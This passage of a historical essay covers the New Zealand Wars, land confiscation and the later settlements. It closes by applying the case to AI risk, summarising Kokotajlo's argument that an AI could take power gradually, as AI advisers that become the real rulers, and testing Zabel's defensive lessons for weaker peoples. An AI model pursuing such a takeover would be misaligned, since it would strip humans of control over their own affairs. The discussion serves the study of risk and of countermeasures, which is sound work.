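The settler population could replace its losses many times over. The figures below are rounded from estimates and colonial censuses, and the early Māori counts are rough.

| Year | Māori | Settlers |
|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 70,000–90,000 | 2,000 |
| 1858 | 56,000 | 59,000 |
| 1874 | 47,000 | 300,000 |
| 1896 | 42,000 | 703,000 |
| 1901 | 45,500 | 773,000 |

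Disease caused much of the Māori decline. Measles, influenza, whooping cough and tuberculosis were new to the country and killed many people, especially children. Losing land led to poorer food and housing, which left people more vulnerable to infection. The fighting killed far fewer. Roughly 2,000 Māori opponents of the Crown died in the wars, equal to at most about a seventh of the net fall in the Māori population between 1858 and 1896.

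Settler numbers grew through births and immigration. Gold discoveries in the South Island brought a rush of people from 1861, and in the 1870s the government borrowed heavily to bring in immigrants and build railways. Hilliard reports Matthew Wright's view that these public works were also a "native policy", because a railway through the middle of the North Island would take settlers into Māori country.

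National totals exaggerate the settlers' advantage during the fighting. The two peoples were about equal in number when the wars of the 1860s began, and many of the new arrivals lived in the South Island, far from any battle. Nearly all Māori lived in the North Island. Settler population growth alone could not have defeated the Kīngitanga in nine months, and most of Cameron's army came from overseas. But the growth made recovery very unlikely, because a Māori movement that rebuilt its strength over ten years would have faced a colony several times larger than before.

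### Māori allies of the Crown

Most Māori did not join the Kīngitanga's war. If about a quarter of the 56,000 Māori in 1858 were men of fighting age, they numbered some 14,000, and the movement mobilised at most 4,000. According to the publisher's summary of Ron Crosby's *Kūpapa* (2015), a history of the Crown's Māori allies, Māori who sided with the Crown or stayed neutral probably outnumbered those who fought it.

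The reasons for supporting the Crown varied by place and over time. Many disputes over land and standing went back to the Musket Wars, and Pugsley draws on another of Crosby's books to argue that they greatly affected the later fighting. Allegiances also changed, as Te Wherowhero's had.

In the lower Waikato, the chiefs Te Wheoro and Waata Kukutai sided with the government and built pā beside the river. From August 1863 their people carried army stores by canoe. At Raglan, on the west coast, Grey offered Wiremu Nera money to build a road that would threaten the Kīngitanga from behind. Nera agreed, but opposition from the King's supporters forced him to start it on Crown land.

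Some Māori sided with the Crown because they feared Te Kooti, whether or not they cared about British sovereignty. In November 1868 his followers killed about 70 men, women and children at Matawhero, in Poverty Bay. Leask describes how they murdered the husband of Maraea Mōrete, of Te Aitanga-a-Māhaki, and took her and her child captive. She risked her life by refusing to marry Te Kooti, escaped during a battle, and later gave evidence at the trials of his men.

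Crosby's view that the Crown might not have won without Māori allies is most convincing for the last years of the wars. The summary of his book describes front-line combat in the final two years as almost entirely between Māori forces. The imperial regiments had left by then, and the colony relied on commanders such as Rāpata Wahawaha of Ngāti Porou, an East Coast iwi. Belich also finds it hard to see how the Crown could have won the later wars without Māori help.

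In the north in 1845–46, Nene's men fought alongside the British and gave them local knowledge and several warnings, which Despard mostly ignored. The Crown hardly won that war, and it might well have lost without them. In the Waikato, the Crown's Māori allies did little of the fighting, but their canoes helped to keep the army at Te Rore supplied after the steamer *Avon* sank, as did the depots and the steamer *Koheroa*.

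Māori neutrality may have helped Cameron more than active support did. If another 4,000 men had joined the King, the movement could have kept twice as many people at the front, or held Pāterangi and raided the road at the same time, though it is doubtful that it could have fed and armed them.

The allies paid heavily for their part. By Te Ara's estimate they suffered nearly a third of all deaths on the Crown's side.

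### Which explanations compete?

According to Foy, historians before 1986 commonly treated British victory as inevitable because Britain had more men and better weapons. Belich argued that Māori won the Northern War, fought the British to a stalemate in Taranaki and lost in the Waikato only to a vastly larger army. In an article that Taylor quotes, Belich denies that the British had any qualitative superiority and says they won through "overwhelming numbers", as the Goths had beaten the Romans.

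Taylor, who was serving in the New Zealand Army when he wrote his thesis, replies that small and badly equipped forces have sometimes beaten larger ones. He attributes the result to the quality of British supply and a strategy that set an army able to fight for years against people who had to go home to farm. Such victories show that numbers do not guarantee success, but not that Cameron could have managed with a smaller force. In July 1863 Cameron had about 3,000 men in the field, and raids on the road held him up for three months. By late December he had 12,000 and was advancing.

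In practice, the Crown's advantages in numbers and supply depended on each other. The 12,000 men in the Waikato could not have stayed there without the supply line, which would have broken without enough men to guard it. Belich accepts more of this than Taylor's criticism suggests. He wrote that the British solved their basic supply problems with complete success, and that no soldier starved in the Waikato.

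Taylor's claim about quality is harder to judge, because he chose not to examine Māori supply in detail. The British supply record was also uneven. In January 1866 Major General Trevor Chute led a force through the bush east of Mount Taranaki. The march should have taken three days but took nine, and his men ate two of their packhorses.

Belich and his critics disagree about whether the British were better at anything besides assembling troops. Belich's flat denial that they were goes too far. Meremere fell because Cameron had armoured steamers that the Kīngitanga could not stop, which is a technological advantage by any ordinary definition. Belich also calls Cameron one of the best Victorian generals and a "superb organiser", which seems to be a qualitative advantage.

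Pugsley gives Cameron still more credit. He argues that the general deliberately crossed the Mangatāwhiri in midwinter to secure the road, bring in militia and wait for the *Pioneer*, so Māori raids did not cause the delay that followed. But in a letter of 30 July, Cameron blamed the number of men needed to guard the road, which counts against this argument. Cameron may have expected raids and still underestimated them. Even without raids, he would have struggled to get past Meremere before the *Pioneer* arrived in October.

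Matthew Wright also rates British soldiering more highly than Belich does. Hilliard explains that Wright rejects the idea that the Northern War was only a paper victory for the British, and that he thinks Tītokowaru was less of a threat to the colony than Belich does. Hilliard also observes that Belich found it hard to separate showing that Māori acted with skill and purpose from showing that they succeeded, whereas Wright can take the skill for granted and still conclude that they lost. Pāterangi supports Wright on this point, since its garrison had to give up a first-class piece of engineering.

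The role of Māori allies is consistent with all of these accounts except the popular one of a war between two peoples. It also limits how much Belich's explanation can account for. The Crown's forces were largest in 1864, but the fighting continued for eight more years, and most of the imperial regiments left within the first two or three.

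## Land confiscation and the wars it prolonged

Governor Grey took no land when he made peace in the north in 1846, and the people who had followed Heke and Kawiti did not go to war with the Crown again. In the 1860s the colonial government confiscated more than a million hectares, a policy that Māori call raupatu. Ministers wanted the land to pay for the war, reward the soldiers and stop the defeated tribes from recovering. Confiscation took much of the farmland that had fed the Kīngitanga's fighters, but it also gave people in South Taranaki a new reason to fight.

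### The New Zealand Settlements Act

Premier Alfred Domett proposed confiscating land to Grey on 5 May 1863, two months before the invasion of the Waikato, according to Te Ara's *Te tango whenua*. Grey and his ministers drew up their plans before the troops crossed the border, and recruited soldiers by promising them a share of the land, according to Waitangi Treaty Grounds' *NZ Settlements Act 1863*.

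On the eve of the invasion, the government ordered Māori in the Manukau district, near Auckland, and on the northern edge of the Waikato to swear allegiance and hand in their weapons. Anyone who refused would "forfeit the right to the possession of their lands", in words quoted by NZHistory. According to John Gorst, a former government magistrate in the Waikato, many of the people at Māngere, Pūkaki and Ihumātao were old and infirm. He reported that nearly all the residents chose to join their relatives in the Waikato, and that colonial soldiers and neighbouring settlers looted what they left behind.

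The Royal Commission to Inquire into Confiscations of Native Lands, in *Confiscated Native Lands and Other Grievances* (1928), accepted Gorst's account and found that the government had done these people a grave injustice. Historians usually call it the Sim Commission, after its chairman, the judge Sir William Sim. Its criticisms of the Crown carry more weight because its terms of reference favoured the Crown, ruling out any argument that Māori who had rejected the Queen's authority could rely on the Treaty of Waitangi.

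The New Zealand Parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act on 3 December 1863, less than two weeks after Rangiriri fell. In the preamble, it accused Māori in several districts of trying to exterminate or expel the settlers, and declared that the best remedy was to bring in enough settlers "able to protect themselves".

- Who was in rebellion (section 2). The governor and his ministers had to be satisfied that a tribe, part of a tribe or a "considerable number" of its members had been in rebellion since 1 January 1863. They could then proclaim a district around any land those people owned or occupied.
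- What the Crown could take (sections 3 and 4). Inside the district, they could choose sites for settlement and take any land they required for them. It became Crown land at once, free of every other claim, whoever the owner was.
- Who could claim compensation (sections 5 to 7). Owners could claim the value of their land unless they had fought the Crown, or had aided, "comforted" or encouraged people who did. Those who had taken part in attacks on people or property, or had disobeyed an order to give up their weapons, also got nothing. Claimants living in the colony had six months to apply in writing.
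- Who decided the claims (sections 8 to 15). Special Compensation Courts heard them, under judges whom the governor and his ministers could appoint and dismiss. A claimant could ask for arbitration instead. Payment was in money.
- Who got the land (sections 16 to 18). The governor had to lay out enough towns and farms for the men who had contracts promising them land for military service. He could then sell or let the rest.
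- Where the money went (section 19). Income from sales was to repay the cost of suppressing the rebellion, founding the settlements and compensating owners. Anything left could go to people who had lost property in the fighting.

The Crown could take land without a court finding anyone guilty. A loyal family could lose its farm when its neighbours lost theirs, and then had to prove its loyalty to get compensation. Read literally, the law denied compensation to a woman who had fed her brother while he was fighting, because she had "comforted" a rebel.

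Parliament changed the confiscation rules several times. In the official report *Further Papers Relative to Confiscated Lands* (1873), St. John lists Acts that set a deadline of 3 December 1867 for taking land and let the governor make reserves for "returned rebels". An Act of 1866 let the government pay compensation in land instead of money and validated everything already done under the earlier Acts.

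Whether people counted as rebels could depend on the Crown's earlier actions. The Act did not cover those who had fought only in the Taranaki war of 1860–61. But in April 1863 troops occupied the Tātaraimaka block, south-west of New Plymouth, which Māori had refused to give up until the government gave up Waitara. The Sim Commission called this a declaration of war that "forced them into the position of rebels", and concluded that Taranaki Māori should have lost no land.

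In the eastern Bay of Plenty, Māori killed the missionary Carl Völkner and the government agent James Fulloon in 1865. The commission acknowledged that these killings were crimes but not rebellion. On 2 September Grey announced that the war was over and that he would take no more land because of it. Two days later he proclaimed martial law in the districts where the two men had died. About 500 troops landed at Ōpōtiki and met local resistance, which the government used in January 1866 as grounds for confiscation. The commission thought the penalty fair for every tribe except Whakatōhea, whose losses it judged slightly too heavy.

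It considered the Waikato confiscation excessive but not wholly wrong, because it believed some of the King's supporters had planned to attack Auckland. It saw no injustice at Tauranga, partly because few people had complained at the time. The Waitangi Tribunal later rejected the claim that Tauranga Māori had been in rebellion, according to Scoop's *Waitangi Tribunal releases Te Raupatu o Tauranga Moana report*.

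### How much land, and who got it back

The often-quoted figure of 1.3 million hectares is the total the Crown confiscated across the colony, as Tupu.nz's *Mā te whenua e whanake ai te whānau* correctly presents it. Pages such as the University of Waikato's *Waikato Confiscation* quote it under a heading about Waikato alone, so it is easy to mistake for that district's total. The Sim Commission's totals for four districts add up to 3,215,172 acres (1.30 million hectares). Waikato, including the blocks near Auckland, accounts for 1,202,172 acres (0.49 million hectares) of this.

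The table gives the commission's figures in acres, rounded to the nearest thousand.

| District | Confiscated at first | Later bought by the Crown | Returned to Māori | Finally confiscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taranaki | 1,275,000 | 557,000 | 256,000 | 462,000 |
| Waikato | 1,202,000 | – | 314,000 | 888,000 |
| Bay of Plenty | 448,000 | – | 231,000 | 211,000 |
| Tauranga | 290,000 | 93,000 | 147,000 | 50,000 |
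| Total | 3,215,000 | 650,000 | 948,000 | 1,611,000 |

(In the Bay of Plenty, owners had sold another 6,000 acres privately before the confiscation.)

By this count, the Crown finally confiscated half the land, or about 650,000 hectares. Even this may be slightly too high, because the Bay of Plenty figure seems to include 87,000 acres, claimed by Ngāti Awa, that the government gave to its Te Arawa allies. newzealandwars.co.nz's *Land Confiscations* gives a higher starting total of 3,490,737 acres. The difference probably comes mostly from confiscations in Hawke's Bay, which the four totals leave out.

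The Crown's purchases do not show that it treated the owners generously, because it had already proclaimed the land its own, which left the sellers little power to refuse or bargain. At Tauranga it paid about three shillings an acre for the Te Puna and Katikati blocks. By 1873 it had sold 160,805 acres of confiscated Waikato land at an average of 11s 3d an acre, although roads and surveys would have made some of that land more valuable.

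The government did not always return land to the people who had lost it. In the Waikato, by St. John's figures, it had allotted 181,516 acres to loyal Māori and 119,705 acres to others. Half of the loyal share was a single block at Te Akau, granted to 13 trustees. Even if all the "others" were former opponents, they received only a tenth of the confiscated area. In the Bay of Plenty, 1,717 "surrendered rebels" got 61 acres each, while 1,074 loyal claimants averaged about 90.

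Loyalty to the government gave Māori little protection from confiscation. Ngāti Rāhiri, north of Waitara, complained that the government had taken 4,000 of their 20,000 acres for soldiers although they had always been loyal. In 1873 the government offered either to survey their remaining land at its own expense or to pay them a sum for farm tools. Further south, a Compensation Court had awarded 400 acres each to 40 people in 1866, and 16 acres each to 79 others who had been away for a long time. Seven years later, officials were still working out where most of this land was.

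A commission of inquiry eventually found that the Crown had broken most of its promises in Taranaki, according to the Taranaki Iwi website. From December 1880 a second commission selected about 118,520 acres to return to 1,855 people, an average of 64 acres each. It gave them individual titles, although their hapū had held the land in common.

### Soldiers on the land

The Department of Conservation catalogue of fortifications points out that the Act brought the army's strategy into line with the government's political aims, because the Crown could now win the war by taking land. Troops would capture a district and hold it from redoubts, and soldiers would then settle there as farmers. Taranaki Iwi describes a chain of redoubts and blockhouses (small timber forts) on newly confiscated land in Taranaki between 1863 and 1865. The troops used them as bases for the next advance and put military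 settlers behind the line. The blockhouses suited this work because a few men could defend them.

Military settlement needed only a small part of the land. St. John's tables add up to about 252,000 acres for military settlers, 9 per cent of the 2.83 million acres he counts as confiscated. His total is lower than the Sim Commission's mainly because he counts only 50,000 acres at Tauranga. Many of the soldiers did not stay. A "very large portion" of their land in the Waikato was unoccupied, and most of it had passed to owners who lived elsewhere. The government still held more than half of the confiscated land, including large areas of swamp, steep hills and forest.

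The confiscated land also did not pay for the war. Parliament had authorised a £3 million loan in the same session as the Settlements Act, according to the New Zealand Gazette's *Official Despatch Publication*. Nearly all the land sales took place in the Waikato and South Taranaki, and by mid-1873 sales there had raised about £136,000, less than 5 per cent of that sum. According to Te Ara, Donald McLean, the minister responsible for Māori affairs, had concluded in 1869 that the confiscations were an expensive mistake. Sir William Martin, the former chief justice, had warned in 1863 that taking land in Ireland had left only a "brooding sense of wrong".

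Confiscation weakened the Kīngitanga. The Waikato tribes lost almost all their land, and Ngāti Hauā about a third of theirs. After 1864 soldiers and settlers occupied the fields that had fed the garrisons at Meremere and Pāterangi, so the King's supporters could not have built and manned another line of forts there.

But some of those who had fought hardest kept their land. In November 1864 ministers complained to Grey that his plan spared Ngāti Maniapoto and punished others who were less guilty. Grey modified the plan, but Ngāti Maniapoto still lost no land. The confiscation line roughly followed the limit of the army's advance, and Ngāti Maniapoto lived beyond it.

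According to NZHistory's *Legacy of war*, King Tāwhiao and many of his Waikato people went to live with Ngāti Maniapoto, and British troops did not pursue them. The boundary became known as the aukati, a line not to be crossed. Grey had invaded the Waikato to end the Kīngitanga's rival authority, but the movement governed itself south of the aukati, in the King Country, for nearly 20 years. Europeans who entered without permission risked their lives. The colony kept a line of fortified posts facing the boundary, and the latest in the Department of Conservation's catalogue is a camp at Kāwhia dating from 1883. Tāwhiao laid down his weapons in front of a government officer in 1881, and over the next few years Ngāti Maniapoto leaders agreed to let a railway through.

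### The Native Land Court

Over the longer term, Māori lost far more land through purchase than through confiscation. By rough modern estimates, they owned about 80 per cent of the North Island in 1860 and about 40 per cent in the early 1890s. They lost roughly 4.5 million hectares in that period, about seven times the area the Crown finally confiscated.

The Native Land Court, which Parliament set up under Acts of 1862 and 1865, made much of this buying possible. It replaced customary ownership with certificates of title, which made land easier to sell. According to Tupu.nz, the court could name no more than ten owners on a certificate, however large the block, and everyone else in the hapū lost their legal share. A buyer then had to persuade only those named. newzealandwars.co.nz's *Land Loss* records that the court was nicknamed the "engine of destruction" and that many Māori tried to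 boycott it.

At Tauranga the Crown kept about 50,000 of the 290,000 acres it had confiscated. It bought another 90,000 acres, and over the next 20 years the Crown and private buyers acquired about 75,000 acres of the land it had "returned". In total, Māori lost about three-quarters of the district, and less than a quarter of that loss was confiscated land the Crown had kept. Iwi that had fought for the Crown also lost land through purchase. Purchase was harder to resist by force than confiscation because the sellers were often members of the same community.

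### Tītokowaru's war, 1868–69

In South Taranaki the confiscation had little practical effect until surveyors and settlers arrived. Troops had marched through the district in 1865–66, burning villages and crops. Riwha Tītokowaru, a Ngāruahine leader who had fought in that campaign, declared 1867 a year of peace and urged local tribes to accept that the war was over. But in early 1868 settlers began to occupy more of the farmland, and his people had to choose between resisting and going hungry. At first they took survey equipment, pulled down fences and stole stock. In June they killed three settlers who were cutting timber.

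Tītokowaru had only about 60 fighters, so he needed the colonial troops to attack him on ground he had prepared, as Kawiti had in 1845. He used raids and threats to provoke them. Before dawn on 12 July his men attacked Turuturumōkai, a small and badly maintained redoubt. According to NZHistory's *Tītokowaru's war*, they killed 10 of its 22 defenders and wounded six, losing three of their own men. They also cut out the heart of the garrison's commander in a revived war ritual. Tītokowaru had already announced that he had begun to eat human flesh, which he knew would frighten settlers.

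Thomas McDonnell, the colonial commander, set out for revenge. On 7 September he led 360 men through the forest to Tītokowaru's village, Te Ngutu o te Manu, "the beak of the bird". They got lost and gave away their approach. The pā did not look strong, but Tītokowaru had kept only about 20 men inside it and hidden the other 40 around the clearing, many in rifle pits. When the troops charged, they came under fire from several sides. More than 50 colonists were killed or wounded, and the dead included Gustavus von Tempsky of the Forest Rangers. Tītokowaru again lost three men.

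Hundreds of colonial troops then deserted or refused to re-enlist. Some of the Whanganui Māori fighting beside them went home because they felt Tītokowaru's mana, his authority and spiritual power, was now greater than the government's. Colonel George Whitmore replaced McDonnell as commander. The troops fell back towards Whanganui, and Tītokowaru followed with about 200 fighters.

At Moturoa, on 7 November, Whitmore attacked what appeared to be a half-built pā. Its palisade hid a two-level firing trench and three low towers of packed earth. The defenders held their fire until the storming party was very close, then moved into rifle pits on the flanks. The government force had 19 men killed and 20 wounded, while Tītokowaru had one killed. One colonial officer later put the attackers' losses at 52. Whitmore had failed to discover what was behind the palisade, much as Despard had at Ōhaeawai.

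Most of the colonial force then left for the East Coast to fight Te Kooti. Tītokowaru used the lull to build Tauranga Ika, about 29 kilometres from Whanganui. It was a palisaded fort like Ruapekapeka, with sides that curved inwards so that defenders could fire across the front. Whitmore inspected it later and thought no troops in the world could have cut their way in against good marksmen.

He came back in January 1869 with about 800 Armed Constabulary, some cavalry and 200 Māori allies. On 2 February his men dug in within 100 yards of the pā, and two Armstrong guns shelled it with little effect. Cowan writes in *The New Zealand wars* that the soldiers sang in their trenches that evening and some of the defenders called for more. By daybreak every man, woman and child in the pā had gone.

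Whitmore thought Tītokowaru's people had left Tauranga-ika out of fear. Kimble Bent, a British deserter who lived with them, told Cowan long afterwards that Tītokowaru had destroyed his spiritual authority by sleeping with another chief's wife, and that a council of chiefs had decided it would be disastrous to stay. NZHistory's *Titokowaru's Tauranga-ika -pa* gives this as the most likely reason. Cowan accepts it too, but thinks the sight of Whitmore's army and guns settled the matter.

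The main evidence is the story told by Bent, who was there but told it decades later. Leaving a pā by night was also normal practice, and the garrison still had an open route into the forest, so its departure may not need a special explanation. More unusually, whole hapū left Tītokowaru's army within days, although it had never lost a battle. Bent's story can explain why they left, but fear of a bombardment that had barely hurt anyone cannot.

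The rest of the war was a pursuit through the forest. Tītokowaru's people could still mount ambushes, and on 18 February they killed seven of ten constables who had crossed the Waitōtara River to pick peaches. But they had lost their fields and stores, and according to Bent they lived on tree-fern pith, fungus and grubs, and did not dare light fires by day. They were also running out of powder, lead and the percussion caps needed to fire their guns. Some of the last groups surrendered in a swamp in March. Tītokowaru escaped to the upper Waitara, and the government left him alone.

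The defeat also let the government use the land. St. John reports that the fighting of 1868 had temporarily halted a scheme to lease out a strip of it. In 1873 the government sold nearly 14,000 acres in the area for about £36,000, more than £2 10s an acre.

### How close did Tītokowaru come?

Belich thinks Tītokowaru posed perhaps the greatest threat to European dominance in New Zealand's history. He calls Tītokowaru "arguably the best general New Zealand has ever produced" (quoted by NZHistory) and argues that Pākehā later forgot the war "as a child forgets a nightmare". Wright rates the danger lower. Te Ara's *Titokowaru* (2009), reprinted from a 1966 encyclopaedia, praises his skill but ranks him second to Te Kooti as a guerrilla and stresses that the troops he lured into the bush were untrained.

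Tītokowaru stopped the settlement of South Taranaki for several months, but he never came close to overthrowing the colony. Settlers fled, troops abandoned their posts, and his people lived on the land again. He had about 400 fighters at his peak, while the force defending Whanganui grew to nearly 2,000 over the summer. Taking the town would have meant attacking fortified positions, which had been as damaging for Māori as for the British.

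A wider rising might have changed this. If the Kīngitanga had joined the war while Te Kooti was fighting in the east, the colony would have faced three enemies with hardly any imperial troops left. The King's followers did not invade, though they may have been linked to a raid in North Taranaki in February 1869. The threat was serious, but it depended on Kīngitanga support, and Tītokowaru's own coalition broke up.

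### Te Kooti's war, 1868–72

The link between confiscation and Te Kooti's war is less direct. Te Kooti, of the Rongowhakaata iwi in Poverty Bay, had fought on the government's side in 1865. Officials suspected him of helping the enemy, and in 1866 they sent him to the Chatham Islands without trial, along with captured followers of Pai Mārire. He founded a new faith, Ringatū, there. In July 1868 he and nearly 300 others seized a ship, sailed home and asked to pass inland in peace. The local magistrate, Reginald Biggs, demanded their weapons and pursued them.

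Exile without trial was the immediate grievance, but the quarrel was also about land. While the prisoners were away, the government had been using a separate 1866 law to press the Poverty Bay tribes to give up land. On 18 December 1868, while the district was at war, two of the tribes signed a deed ceding it to the Crown.

By then Te Kooti's followers had killed an estimated 50 to 70 people at Matawhero, on the night of 9–10 November. The dead included both settlers and Māori, among them Biggs and his family. The massacre came two days after Moturoa and forced Whitmore to leave the west coast just when Tītokowaru was strongest.

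In January 1869 Whitmore and a large Ngāti Porou force besieged Te Kooti at Ngātapa, an old hilltop pā inland. The garrison ran short of water and escaped down a cliff at night. The besiegers hunted them down and shot probably around a hundred prisoners without trial. Te Kooti reached the Urewera mountains, where Tūhoe sheltered him. Tūhoe had lost land in the Bay of Plenty confiscation, although some of their kin had taken no part in the fighting that led to it.

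Te Kooti made one more stand in a fort, at Te Pōrere, south of Lake Taupō. The main fortification was a square earth redoubt in the British style, about 20 metres across, with walls two to three metres high. The design was seriously flawed because defenders could not point their guns down through the loopholes at attackers in the ditch and had to lean over the top of the wall to fire. At Ōhaeawai the loopholes had been at ground level, where the attackers would be standing. On 4 October 1869 colonial troops and Māori allies stormed Te Pōrere and killed 37 people. Te Kooti escaped with a wounded hand.

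No one attacked a prepared fort in New Zealand again. Te Kooti's followers were too few to hold one and had no farms to supply it. For more than two years they moved through the forest in small groups, raiding for food, guns and recruits. Their Māori pursuers knew the bush and could travel just as lightly.

The government also attacked the communities that fed Te Kooti. In May 1869 Whitmore sent columns into the Urewera, where they burned villages and destroyed crops and stored food. Later expeditions did the same. Tūhoe could rebuild a house fairly quickly, but the loss of seed potatoes before winter threatened the following year's food as well. Many Tūhoe leaders had made peace by 1871, some on condition that they help find Te Kooti.

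Te Kooti was never caught. In May 1872 he crossed the aukati, or boundary, into the King Country, where the Kīngitanga protected him, and the government pardoned him in 1883.

Māori resistance to confiscation continued without guns. When surveying began again in Taranaki in 1878, Tītokowaru supported the prophets Te Whiti and Tohu of Parihaka, whose followers pulled up survey pegs and ploughed settlers' land. Almost 1,600 constables and volunteers invaded the village in 1881 and destroyed it, according to NZHistory's *Riwha Tītokowaru*. No one at Parihaka fought back. The government imprisoned Tītokowaru for eight months.

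### Apologies and settlements

The Sim Commission recommended yearly payments of £5,000 for Taranaki, £3,000 for Waikato and £300 for Whakatōhea. It also proposed a single payment of £300 for the wrong done at Parihaka, according to Te Atiawa, a Taranaki iwi. The Crown did not formally apologise to Waikato for the invasion and confiscation until the Waikato Raupatu Claims Settlement Act, which Queen Elizabeth II assented to in person on 3 November 1995. The settlement was worth $170 million in land and money, and it ruled out further inquiries into the tribe's raupatu claims, as New Zealand Legislation shows. Tūhoe received the same sum in 2014, with an apology that referred to "scorched earth warfare". By August 2018 Parliament had passed 73 settlements of historical claims of all kinds, worth a total of $2.24 billion, according to company director Rob Campbell in the NZ Herald. In January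 2025 Parliament recognised Taranaki Maunga, the mountain at the centre of the Taranaki confiscations, as a legal person, and the Crown apologised for taking it. Waitangi Treaty Grounds says that settlements have made many iwi economically stronger but can never fully make up for what they lost.

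## What the case suggests for human countermeasures to AI

Some people who study the risks of AI worry that AI systems could take power from humans. Nobody has seen this happen, so they look at older cases in which a society met a stronger newcomer. Most of the discussion concerns the Americas, where a few hundred Europeans brought down large empires within a few years. New Zealand is different because Māori had dealt with Europeans for decades before they fought the British Army, and they lost even though they had developed a good defence against its artillery.

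### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca Empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, took the emperor hostage and ruled through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers. By 1513 he had seized key ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from enemies with more cannon.

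Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone explains the conquest of Mexico. He argues that 500 local warriors, given Cortés's equipment and trained to use it, would probably not have succeeded. He guesses that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, because they had done this kind of thing before and their opponents had not. By the final assault, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and at least 80,000 local allies. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo stresses that the conquerors gained power in steps, and that rivals could become allies with or without a fight first.

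He concludes that an AI system might take over with only a modest advantage in software and strategy. It might not fight humans directly. He imagines a war between two groups of people in which one group has AI advisers, and the advisers gradually become the real rulers of the winning side.

Readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Smallpox swept Mexico during the Spanish conquest, and Pizarro arrived during a plague and a civil war. Kokotajlo first added a caveat that his conclusion held "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books, without explaining in the essay what had changed his mind. Afonso's case answers the objection better, because he won without plague or civil war to help him. But Afonso took ports, so his success doesn't show that a small force could have conquered a healthy Aztec or Inca empire.

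How small these forces were is also debatable. An army with 80 local soldiers for every Spaniard looks as much like a revolt against the Aztecs as a Spanish invasion. Kokotajlo counts winning allies as part of the conquerors' skill, and the Spanish did end up ruling those allies too.

Kokotajlo claims that small forces occasionally conquer large territories quickly. New Zealand does not refute this, but it fits the pattern badly. The Crown needed some 10,000 imperial soldiers at the peak, and the wars went on for 27 years. This suggests that conquest takes longer and requires more soldiers when the defenders have had time to learn.

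### What writers on AI have said about Māori

Claire Zabel's forum post *Some random thoughts about historical colonization conflicts* compares the Aztecs with the Indigenous peoples of New Zealand and Australia. She says she read much less about these two countries than about the Aztecs, and that she discussed them with AI systems. She thinks colonisation was catastrophic in both countries, but noticeably worse in Australia. Māori kept more of their land and culture, and had more legal recognition.

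Zabel gives several reasons. Māori had guns, strong forts, larger forces, and chiefs the British could negotiate with. They were also more useful as trading partners. Britain settled New Zealand about 50 years later than Australia, by which time the treatment of Aboriginal Australians had become an embarrassment and a humanitarian movement had grown.

Comparing two countries cannot show how much each of these reasons mattered. Māori military strength in general might explain why Britain sought a treaty, but British defeats at pā (Māori forts) cannot, because the Treaty of Waitangi was signed five years before British troops first attacked one.

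Online discussions of AI have also cited the Musket Wars as a case in which early knowledge of European technology helped some of the people who had it. The first tribes to buy guns gained at their neighbours' expense, but Māori as a whole suffered terribly, which is a discouraging precedent for an arms race in AI. The comparison leaves out that the Musket Wars gave Māori the experience with guns and trenches that they used against the British in 1845. The wars also left grievances that later led some tribes to fight for the Crown.

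*A Brief History of the Māori Economy* (2021) uses the musket to show how easily people interpret past events in modern terms, and "arms race" is arguably one such term. Māori also have a more direct interest in AI. A Stanford Humanities Center essay, based on discussions with cultural and technological experts in New Zealand, raises the question of whether AI will speed up the loss of Indigenous languages.

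### Zabel's lessons and the New Zealand record

Zabel draws several lessons for people facing a stronger power. She does not test them against particular campaigns, so the assessments here are not hers.

Zabel advises keeping the gap in technology as small as possible. In 1845 both sides carried muskets, and the defenders of Ōhaeawai could not have stopped the assault without theirs. Māori never caught up in artillery, and buying cannon did them little good. Trenches and underground shelters helped far more, because they made the British guns less effective. This worked until the British brought something the forts could not counter, such as the armoured steamers that passed Meremere. The record supports Zabel's advice, but it also shows that a weaker side can sometimes reduce the value of a weapon it cannot match.

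The case strongly supports her next piece of advice, to adopt the opponent's technology quickly. Māori took up potatoes and writing as well as guns, and *A Brief History of the Māori Economy* says they were probably more literate than the Europeans by mid-century. But they could not make muskets or percussion caps, and both the defenders of Ōrākau and Tītokowaru's people ran short of ammunition. People who adopt AI for their own defence may also depend on a few suppliers. Unlike Māori, they might also need to defend themselves against the tool they had adopted.

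The record also supports coordination, with more reservations. Most Māori stayed out of the Kīngitanga's war, and with more fighters the movement might have held out longer. But unity also had drawbacks. The government treated the new King as a rival and invaded his territory. At Ōrākau, the coalition outvoted its most experienced commander and chose a site without water. Foy counts decentralised command among the things that made the Kīngitanga fight better, so coordination did not have to mean a single commander.

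Zabel suggests that a weaker people should make clear what an attacker would lose, if possible without violence that invites reprisals. The peace of 1846 is the best evidence for this. Grey had just seen how much work it took to capture one fort, he needed his troops elsewhere, and he took no land. Gate Pā did not deter the British, who won at Te Ranga two months later, and the Crown went on to confiscate land around Tauranga. By then Grey had a far larger army, Britain was paying much of the cost of the war, and colonial ministers expected to get land. The prospect of heavy losses is a weak deterrent when they fall mainly on people who do not make the decision. This would be a serious difficulty with AI, because it is unclear what would count as a loss to a software system, although the company or government running it would have plenty to lose.

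Zabel considers understanding the opponent one of the more robust things a weaker side can do, but the New Zealand evidence is less encouraging than she suggests. Simons found that Māori generally had better information than the British. This helped them choose where to fight, and Despard's failed assault at Ōhaeawai shows the danger of attacking without such information. But better information did not make up for the Kīngitanga having far fewer men than Cameron.

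Zabel adds that it helps a people to be worth more as an intact trading partner than as a conquest. But in the Waikato the settlers wanted the land itself, and productive farms made it more attractive. She acknowledges that rich natural resources can make a people more of a target.

Zabel mainly concludes that the best strategy often remains very unclear, even in hindsight. When a commenter replied that the Aztecs should simply have allied with the Spanish, as the people of Tlaxcala did, she answered that this makes the choice look more obvious than it was. Confiscation in New Zealand supports her view, since no rule about when to fight and when to cooperate would have predicted all three of these outcomes: Ngāti Rāhiri stayed loyal and lost land, Te Arawa stayed loyal and gained some, and Ngāti Maniapoto fought hard against the Crown and lost nothing to confiscation.

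### What made the pā work

Zabel and Kokotajlo do not discuss the conditions that allowed the gunfighter pā to succeed. Five conditions seem especially important. The comparisons with AI here are inferences from the military record, not findings by the historians.

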